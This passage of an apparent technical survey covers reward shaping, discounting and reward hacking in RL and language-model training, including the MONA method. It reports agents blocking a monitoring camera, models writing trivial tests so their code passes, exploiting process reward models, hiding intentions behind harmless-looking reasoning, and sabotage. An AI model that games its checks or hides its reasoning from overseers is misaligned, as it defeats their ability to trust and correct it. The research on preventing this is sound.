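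Later work found a related effect in rewards learned from human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a second model to imitate its judgements. They then optimized against the second model and found that too much optimization can lower the score from the first. Here, the effect depends on the degree of optimization as well as the size of the network.

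A designer who tests a shaping bonus on a small agent may therefore find no problem, then get a very different result with a larger one. Correct potential-based shaping avoids this particular risk because it creates no new optimum for the larger agent to find.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with a reward does not normally make it pursue that reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a network that chooses actions directly. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ after each action a in state s by

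change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses this action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. G is the return from that step onwards, and α is the learning rate. The return determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the action, but the network does not have to represent reward.

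Turner gives the example of a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the reward were probably about recognizing rubbish and picking it up, so training strengthens those. The AI might later find out that the button reinforces its behaviour, but it would have no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any concern with the button.

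One objection is that some algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximizes reward. Turner replies that the proofs require far more exploration than is possible in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. The reply is that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as moving right did in CoinRun.

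Turner also argues that a reward is better understood as a tool for building behaviour than as a statement of how good an outcome is, and cites reward shaping as the most prominent example of practitioners already using rewards this way.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner acknowledges. It does not apply to an agent, such as Sorg's bird, that plans with its reward function. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Policy-gradient training could also produce a network that does its own planning, so the training method alone does not determine what the network pursues.

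*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) raises a more general challenge. It argues that although many motivations are compatible with high reward, pursuing reward is one of them. If the reward is flawed, an agent that seeks reward can outscore one that does what the designer intended, so training favours the reward-seeker. On this view, the outcome depends partly on which motivations are more likely to arise in the first place.

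*Physics of RL* (2026) models mathematically when training would favour reward-seeking. Skills specific to one environment are useful only there or in similar environments, while reasoning about how to get reward could be useful everywhere. In the model, training on more varied environments therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking improves performance and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do. If real agents behave like this, the variety that would make a CoinRun agent less likely to pursue a proxy such as moving right could also make it more likely to pursue reward for its own sake. The model is deliberately simple, and nobody has yet tested its assumptions in the experiments the paper proposes.

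Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, agrees that it is not true by definition that agents pursue reward, but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. Turner expects reward to be at most a secondary motivation, but had not analysed agents that start out as language models. Such a model may have already learned the concept of reward from text, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning.

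### After the designer removes a bonus

The two views differ on what happens after the designer removes a shaping bonus. If Turner is right, the bonus has already strengthened certain behaviours, which remain until further training weakens them. If the designer removes the bonus only when training ends, these behaviours remain indefinitely. An agent that pursued reward itself would drop the behaviours once it had good evidence that the bonus was gone. Without such evidence, both agents would continue as before, so researchers can distinguish them only if the agent can observe the change.

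Turner's view also implies a difference between types of shaping. Correct potential-based shaping replaces G in the REINFORCE formula with G − Φ(s). On average, the extra term has no effect, because

Σ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all actions. For any given policy, the shaping therefore changes only the random variation in the updates, not their average. This can still affect which habits form first, but it does not systematically reinforce different ones. A simple bonus for each key does, because it increases G for some actions and not others. The result is exact for REINFORCE. PPO usually relies on a critic, and while the critic is still inaccurate, shaping can change the average update too.

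Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could observe its own rewards and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe every penalty.

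This is as expected on Turner's view, since an agent that pursued reward and understood the penalties should have stopped following its partner. The agent had never been rewarded for following as such, but its training included an extra task, predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner easier to follow. If so, that task helped shape the agent's goal without changing the reward.

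Brown and Young provide the closest evidence on how an earlier reward affects agents after it is replaced. They trained agents in mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross, for 3 million steps, and then trained most of them to reach a different object for another 3 million. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents, even when those features played no part in the second stage of training.

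The first goal also affected what the agents learned from the second. When both goals had the same shape, for example, the agents learned to value the second goal's colour much less than they otherwise would have. A temporary bonus could interfere with later learning in the same way. If an agent learns from the bonus to approach crosses and the task then requires black crosses, the agent may never learn that the colour matters.

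These experiments test shaping only indirectly, because the first goal was the agent's entire reward, which may leave a stronger habit than a bonus added to a task reward. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Still, the experiments show that an agent can keep a goal after the reward for it is removed, even after an equal amount of training on something else.

### Direct tests of shaping and discounting

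Few experiments appear to change only the shaping or only the training discount factor and then measure which goal an agent pursues in a new environment. Most related studies measure how well the agent performs. For example, *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adjusting a shaping reward according to how well the trained policy performs in validation environments with slightly different dynamics. This could select rewards that transfer well, but we can't tell from a good score what the agent is pursuing.

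*Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares rewards for a small robot car trained on a simulated racetrack. A shaped reward with penalties for collisions and for driving near the edge made the car avoid walls excessively, which slowed it down and limited its exploration. A simpler reward for speed, with the episode ending if the car touched the edge, worked better. But on a real car it produced a zigzag course, because the agent had learned to exploit flaws in the simulator by rapidly changing its steering. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for such changes. Since these rewards had different optimal policies, the comparison cannot show whether shaping changes the learned goal when the optimal policy stays the same.

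There is even less evidence on the discount factor. The experiment with monsters and shields changed the length of the episodes, which also changed what the agent experienced. Researchers could test the discount factor more directly by training agents in Keys and Chests with no bonus, a simple key bonus or potential-based shaping, each at a high and a low discount factor. They would then count the useless keys the agents collect in new mazes. With several training runs for each combination, they could separate the effect of the reward from chance.

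### Training on levels that reveal a wrong goal

The CoinRun result suggests that training on some levels where the wrong goal leads to failure could help prevent the agent from learning that goal, but a designer who can't predict the wrong goal may not know which levels those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an adversary to look for them. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return on that level minus the return the policy earns. The adversary picks levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

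Suppose a mouse can earn a reward of at most 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish going to the corner from finding the cheese is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible average. They prove that such a policy exists, but they don't prove that the algorithm will find it.

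Suppose training instead minimizes the policy's worst regret on any level. If going to the corner loses 0.9 on some level, the corner policy's worst regret is at least 0.9. The lowest achievable worst regret is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level could act optimally on each one. Training that brings the worst regret to 0.02 or less therefore rules out the corner policy. The resulting agent loses at most 0.02 on average, whatever mix of these levels it meets later.

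In practice, the adversary has to find the revealing levels and estimate the regret. The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with two adversaries in three grid worlds, including a version of Keys and Chests. The simpler adversary replayed levels with high regret, and the other also made small edits to them. Ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels to produce the right goal in two of the environments, and about 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, both adversaries succeeded with 1% revealing levels, but ordinary training failed with the same share. The editing adversary did well in all three environments with as little as 0.001% revealing levels, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible return for each level.

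Without that program, the adversary used the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level as an estimate. In Keys and Chests, the editing adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. Levels with few chests are the revealing ones, but an agent is unlikely to do well on them by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much return the agent was losing. If there were no revealing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

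The method works well with correct potential-based shaping, which leaves the regret on every level unchanged, but a lower training discount factor changes the regret. If an agent misses a reward 50 steps away because it pursues the wrong goal, that loss has 61% of its full weight at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.5% at 0.9. The loss would therefore add very little to the regret that an adversary measures at 0.9.

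Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the levels that matter. With a simple bonus for each key, an agent that left useless keys behind would have high regret, and the adversary would train it to hoard them.

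## Discounting and step-by-step rewards in language model training

Developers use discounting and added rewards on language models too, usually to shorten a model's reasoning or to guide it step by step.

### An answer as an episode

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process fits an MDP. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Usually the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

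Each new state is the old text plus one token, so the transitions are known exactly and there is no transition model to overfit. This removes one of the usual reasons for a low discount factor. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. With this setting, the return stays finite because answers have a limited length, and every correct answer gets the same return. With a lower γ, a correct answer of K tokens gets a return of about γᴷ, so short correct answers get a higher return than long ones. Some developers want this because every token takes time and computing power.

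### Discounting only the reasoning

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a discount to shorten reasoning. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token in the above-average answers more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely.

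The reward for an answer was

γᴷ × correctness reward + format reward,

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning part. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the answer checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized rapid changes to the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason.

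The two smaller models in the table were trained on GSM8K or on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The two larger ones were trained on a separate collection and then evaluated on four other tests.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
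| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522 | 437 |
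| OlympiadBench | Phi-4 | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

On GSM8K and MATH, answers became 13% to 22% shorter and accuracy hardly changed. On the other tests, answers became 14% to 43% shorter. The large accuracy gains on AMC 2023 are less impressive than they look because the test has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. The researchers reported only discount factors that had matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, and among those they chose the one with the shortest answers. This selection guaranteed equal accuracy in training but didn't depend on the results on new problems.

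### When a short guess beats a long solution

At γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 1,000 reasoning tokens is worth about 0.37, and one after 2,000 is worth about 0.14. A model that writes 1,000 tokens and is right 40% of the time therefore gets a higher average reward (0.147) than one that writes 2,000 tokens and is always right (0.135). At this discount factor, another 1,000 tokens increase the average reward only if they multiply the accuracy by more than 2.7. At γ = 0.9999, they need to multiply it by only about 1.1, and the model that is always right gets an average reward of 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the other.

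Ayoub and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is as accurate as possible, and is the shortest among equally accurate ones. Their proof approximates the value of a policy by

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

where p is its accuracy and L the average length of its correct answers. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks and only breaks ties.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the model and the question. For answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit used for MATH, the error in the approximation is at most about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999, the bound is above 2, even though an answer can be worth at most 1. The researchers also derive an explicit safe value for γ, but for realistic texts it is too close to 1 to give practical guidance. They recommend lowering γ until accuracy in training begins to fall. In a test with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lower values reliably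 shortened the answers, but values that were too low reduced accuracy.

GRPO's formula may explain this loss. Suppose that γ = 0.999 and a group contains two wrong answers and two correct ones, of 500 and 3,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0.61 and 0.05, averaging 0.16. The longer correct answer's reward is below average, so training makes that answer less likely.

If all the answers in a group are correct, even a tiny discount has a strong effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two correct answers of 100 and 200 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 at γ = 0.9999, the same as at γ = 0.9. Without discounting, both would get zero. A γ very close to 1 can therefore shorten answers to questions the model has mastered without much effect on answers to other questions.

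Other methods penalize length directly. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but discounting gives a wrong answer zero reward at any length, while a per-token penalty gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long one. With the penalty, GRPO would therefore train the model to give up quickly on questions it cannot yet solve.

Yang and colleagues describe several more flexible penalties. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers above a token limit and tightens the limit in stages. LCPO trains the model to keep to a length stated in the question. LEASH raises the penalty when answers exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter.

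### Rewards for individual steps

A single reward at the end does not show which step of a solution went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish PRMs that estimate whether a step is correct from those that estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from that step.

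Adding up either kind of score can reward padding. If the scores measure correctness, every further correct step earns more, even if the solution doesn't need it. Liu and colleagues report that models exploited this by writing many correct but irrelevant steps. If the scores measure the chance of success, adding them up counts the same future success repeatedly. A model with an 80% chance of success could collect a total of 8 by writing ten steps that leave this chance unchanged. Marklund and colleagues warn about this mixing of reward and value.

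Negative scores remove the incentive to pad, but they let the model get a higher total by leaving out steps it needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, which is never positive. A step with a 90% probability of being correct gets −0.11, so ten such steps total −1.05. The book also warns that if a PRM rewards steps for looking plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

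### Crediting a solution by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up the step scores is the main cause of these failures. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. That step and all the steps before it receive its score as their return, and later steps receive zero. Adding a padding step that scores above the minimum therefore doesn't raise the solution's value. Researchers already used the minimum score to choose among finished solutions, and PURE uses it in training too.

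To implement this, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the weighted scores as usual, with γ = 1. The smaller T is, the more of the weight falls on the worst step. The table shows one solution from training, with T = 1 and without the comparison to other answers. In steps 1 to 3 the model thinks about its approach, and in the rest it carries out the calculation. Steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong.

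| Step | PRM score | Return, ordinary sum | Return, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The ordinary sum encourages the first three steps and discourages all the others, so the model learns to write about its approach without solving the problem. PURE discourages the whole solution, especially the first mistake. A lower discount factor would not have the same effect, because even at γ = 0, step 1 would have a return of 0.97.

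Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The next table gives the averages for PURE and for a reward based only on the final answer. The model in the last column also received a final-answer reward on a tenth of the problems.

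| Model | Before training | Final answer only | PURE, step scores only | PURE, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Models trained with step scores also learned faster, reaching the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps. The best average, 53.3%, depends heavily on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, where the model scored 82.5%, compared with 60% for training on final answers only. Without that test, its lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. With the other two models, the lead from step scores does not depend on AMC.

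PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to exploit them. In one run this happened at step 270, when the model began to answer with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The PRM gave these outputs high scores, and its score for a step does not depend on whether more steps follow. Taking the minimum does not discourage such answers, because adding a step cannot raise the minimum. The accuracies in the table come from the best saved version of each model, so they do not include the damage from later hacking.

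Comparing each step's score with the average step score of the other answers caused another failure. Solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left no separate steps to score.

Adding final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable at the normal settings, but when the researchers doubled the step scores, training collapsed at step 365. The answer checker had started to accept long, repetitive answers as correct, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive answers did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

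### Potentials with a length-dependent discount

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) rewards changes in a potential instead of scoring each step separately. It divides a response into 8 or 16 segments, with boundaries where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, it makes the model answer immediately eight times, using at most 16 tokens each time. The potential Φ is the fraction of these answers that are correct.

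Each segment then receives the credit

R + α[γₖΦ(end of segment) − Φ(start of segment)],

where R is the reward for the final answer and α is 0.3. The discount factor γₖ depends on the length of the segment. It falls in a straight line from 1 for a segment of no length to 0.9 at a reference length, and stays at 0.9 for longer segments.

For example, the value in brackets is 0.175 for a segment of the reference length that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.21 for a segment half as long that does the same. It is −0.075 for a segment of the reference length that leaves the potential at 0.75. Padding is therefore penalized, most heavily when the model could already answer correctly. Further attempts are not penalized when the potential is zero.

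The table compares SHAPE with ordinary GRPO and with MRT, an earlier method that also uses the chance of answering correctly. It gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the average number of tokens.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
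| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE was the most accurate method for all three models and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than GRPO. Making the discount depend on length mainly shortened the responses. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9 instead, the first model used 13% more tokens on AIME 2024 and 22% more on AIME 2025.

When the researchers let the discount factor fall as low as 0.7, answers became much shorter and accuracy collapsed. They explain that the model can then lose credit for progress. For instance, raising the potential from 7/8 to 1 has a positive value only if the discount factor is above 0.875. But this cannot be the full explanation, because a minimum of 0.8 is also below that threshold, yet it reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 by less than a point.

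### Whether the potential-based guarantee holds

Correct potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the potentials cancel over an episode, leaving only −Φ(question). Standard GRPO gives each answer a single reward for the whole sequence, so correct shaping adds this same amount to the reward of every answer to a question. GRPO then removes it by subtracting the group average. Correct shaping therefore has no effect on these updates, and any shaping term that does affect them has changed the objective.

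For example, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed DIVER, described in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, to make models explore more varied solutions. Their potential measures how much an answer differs from the others in its group. They claim that this preserves the optimal policies, but they do not set the potential to zero at the end of the answer, as Grześ showed to be necessary. Their shaping therefore adds up to an ordinary bonus for being different, equal to γᵀ times the diversity of the finished answer, where T is the answer's length.

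In their own experiment, accuracy fell severely when every answer could earn this diversity bonus, and answers became extremely long because longer ones earned more. A length penalty stopped answers from growing, but accuracy remained poor. The method worked when only correct answers could earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues describe similar restrictions in other methods, such as Posterior-GRPO, which adds a reward for the reasoning only if the outcome is correct.

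SHAPE credits each segment separately, so its potentials can affect learning. The theorem assumes that an action's credit includes all later shaping rewards, but SHAPE includes only the change in potential over the segment itself. In effect, the shaping has a horizon of one segment, while the final reward keeps its full horizon.

This would favour the right segments if the potential were the true chance of eventual success, but SHAPE measures the chance of answering correctly right away. A segment that makes a good guess possible raises this chance, while one that sets up a long calculation may not. The estimates are also noisy. With eight attempts and a true chance of 50%, the standard error is about 0.18, so the apparent gain over a segment may be random error.

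Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the varying discount changes the original objective. They prove a weaker property called task consistency: if α is below 0.5, any correct answer has a higher total reward than any wrong one. This does not ensure that the most accurate policy has the highest expected reward. With eight segments, a short correct answer can have a total reward of 8.3, while a long one can have as little as 8.06 even if the potential reaches 1 in the first segment and stays there. If wrong answers get no reward, a policy that writes the short answer and is right 98% of the time would have a higher expected reward than one that writes the long answer and is always right. The possible loss of accuracy is far smaller than in the example with γ = 0.999, where the policy with the higher expected reward was right only 40% of the time.

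Ai and colleagues also criticize MRT, in which the credit for a segment is R + α[R − Φ(start of segment)]. They argue that this encourages a model to deliberately lower its chances of success so that it can earn a larger bonus for recovering. In their experiments, the potential Φ fell more often with MRT than with SHAPE late in training. But the formula does not create this incentive on average, because the starting potential is already fixed when the model writes the segment, and earlier segments get no credit for having lowered it. The falls may therefore have another cause.

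### Effects outside the trained task

Rewards for brevity or style could teach habits that hurt performance on other tasks. To check for this, Ai and colleagues tested their models, trained only on mathematics, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. For all three models, SHAPE scored higher than GRPO, by 1.1 to 1.8 points in science and 2.3 to 3.2 points in programming. The science test has only 198 questions, so the science difference is two to four questions. Brevity did not visibly reduce accuracy on these tests, but it might on tasks that need much longer work than the training problems.

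The diversity bonus in DIVER also transferred well when it was given only to correct answers. The best version averaged 58.8% on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 55.2% for a GRPO variant without the bonus. The gain within mathematics was smaller, from 40.7% to 43.1%.

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded the quality of the reasoning itself, including whether it was well organized and free of repetition. They trained their reward model only on comparisons between solutions with correct answers, so that it would score the reasoning separately from the result. Adding this reward improved performance by up to 3.9% across a range of tasks. Because those comparisons included no wrong answers, a designer would still need a separate reward for correctness.

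Yang and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit rewards went on to show more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage. They also describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which lightly penalizing undesirable reasoning could improve performance, but penalizing it strongly led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning. A reward that makes each step look better can therefore make it harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is pursuing.

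## Short training horizons as a guard against reward hacking

In the earlier cases, designers shortened the horizon because data were scarce or long answers took a lot of compute. A short horizon can also keep an agent from learning a plan that exploits a flaw in its reward. For example, in the corridor with a bonus for each step towards the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 kept the agent from stepping back and forth forever.

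*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this effect. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired plan only by combining at least two of its steps. For example, an agent might block a sensor, which earns nothing by itself, and then collect rewards that the sensor would have prevented. The method should prevent such plans even if the overseer, the person or program that supplies the reward, does not recognize them.

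### Myopic optimization with approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, the agent receives the immediate task reward, r. The overseer also estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to, and adds this estimate as an approval reward, A. The algorithm then adjusts the agent's choice using only the reward and approval for that one action:

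- Ordinary training maximizes r(s, a) + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state.
- MONA maximizes r(s, a) + A(s, a).

To train a neural network this way, the researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the resulting one-step episodes.

Without the approval, MONA would be the same as training with a discount factor of zero. An agent trained that way takes a reward of 2 now over a reward of 10 in 20 steps. With MONA, an overseer who understands the choice can give an approval of 8.2 for the first step towards the 10, and the agent takes that step because 8.2 is more than 2. The agent can therefore learn long plans, provided each step looks useful to the overseer.

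Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping and note that it is formally similar to heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. MONA corresponds to the extreme case λ = 0, with the approval as the heuristic. They prove that MONA finds the optimal policy if the approval equals the optimal value of the next state. If the approval instead equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

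MONA's approval serves a different purpose from potential-based shaping, which preserves the policy that is optimal for the task reward. If the task reward is flawed, that policy may be a hack. MONA helps only if the approval differs from the return that the flawed reward would eventually give. If an overseer predicted that return perfectly and approved actions accordingly, the agent would learn the hack.

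### A camera and two boxes

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both in.

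A lower discount factor alone could prevent this in some cases. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps, while the hack gets one box in at step 10 and the other at step 15. Ignoring the small penalty per step, the intended solution has the higher discounted return if γ is below about 0.91. But to choose γ, the designer would have to know how long the task and the hack take. At γ = 0, the agent has no reason to push a box towards the hole until it is one push away.

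The researchers based the approval on a policy that pushes in one box as quickly as possible. An action that leaves three steps to the finish gets an approval of 0.97, and one that leaves five gets 0.95. The agent therefore has a reason to make progress at every step, and a detour to block the camera lowers its approval.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives the final rates for agents trained with PPO, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath also trained agents with approval learned from examples, and the table includes the best of those runs.

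| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval was the difference between the estimates of two simple classifiers, one for the probability of intended behaviour and one for the probability of hacking. The agent trained with it had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million for the others. Its average return was −0.36, not far from the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering for all 50 steps. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

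Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With exact approval, one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and long horizons led to hacking. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to the hack. In a real task, the designer would not know how many steps the hack takes.

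In a further test, training started with a policy that always hacked the reward. MONA replaced the hacking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed when training from scratch. The hacking did not outlast the incentive that produced it, probably because the approval gave the agent feedback at every step, so the agent did not have to discover a better plan by making several unusual moves in a row.

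### A model that writes its own tests

Another experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The rating of the tests was weighted one-tenth as much.

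Suppose varied tests get a rating of 0.9 and the model's code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for varied tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.09 for varied tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so varied tests earn more reward.

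The researchers trained ten models with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. After about 500 training steps, the models with ordinary training were hacking heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, one model wrote ten identical tests with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the models wrote code that always returned the same value.

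In this experiment, the MONA models earned less measured reward than the others but did better on separate, high-quality tests of real performance. In a third environment, ordinary training also led a model to hide its use of information it was not supposed to use, and MONA prevented this.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asks Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA models did not write trivial tests too. Correct trivial tests should get the same rating as varied ones, so MONA would not favor either. Lindner answers that the rating model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, as a human reviewer would, and that the language model did not tend to write trivial tests at the start. The researchers did not test a rating based purely on correctness. The result may therefore depend on an overseer who rates the first step of a hack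 at least slightly below honest work.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the second step, a model can write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. This sometimes happened, and the length penalty helped discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step plans.

### How much the overseer can foresee

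Because the overseer's approval replaces the agent's own experience of later rewards, the agent will not learn a good plan that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an agent trained on their approval would probably not have learned it. Missing such moves has no compensating benefit in Go, because the game's reward is perfectly specified.

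Lindner nonetheless expects MONA to exceed human performance, because people can often recognize a good research proposal that they could not have written. Filan suggests testing this by training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and measuring how far the program surpasses that amateur. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward.

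An overseer could try to reduce the loss by making better predictions, but some ways of doing so bring the hacks back. In one test, a fixed model completed the task after each first step, and the resulting reward served as the approval. The agent learned to steer the fixed model towards the hack. If the overseer relied on a prediction market instead, traders might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that a hack would produce it, and the overseer would then approve the first step. At the extreme, an overseer who bases approval on the actual outcome has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

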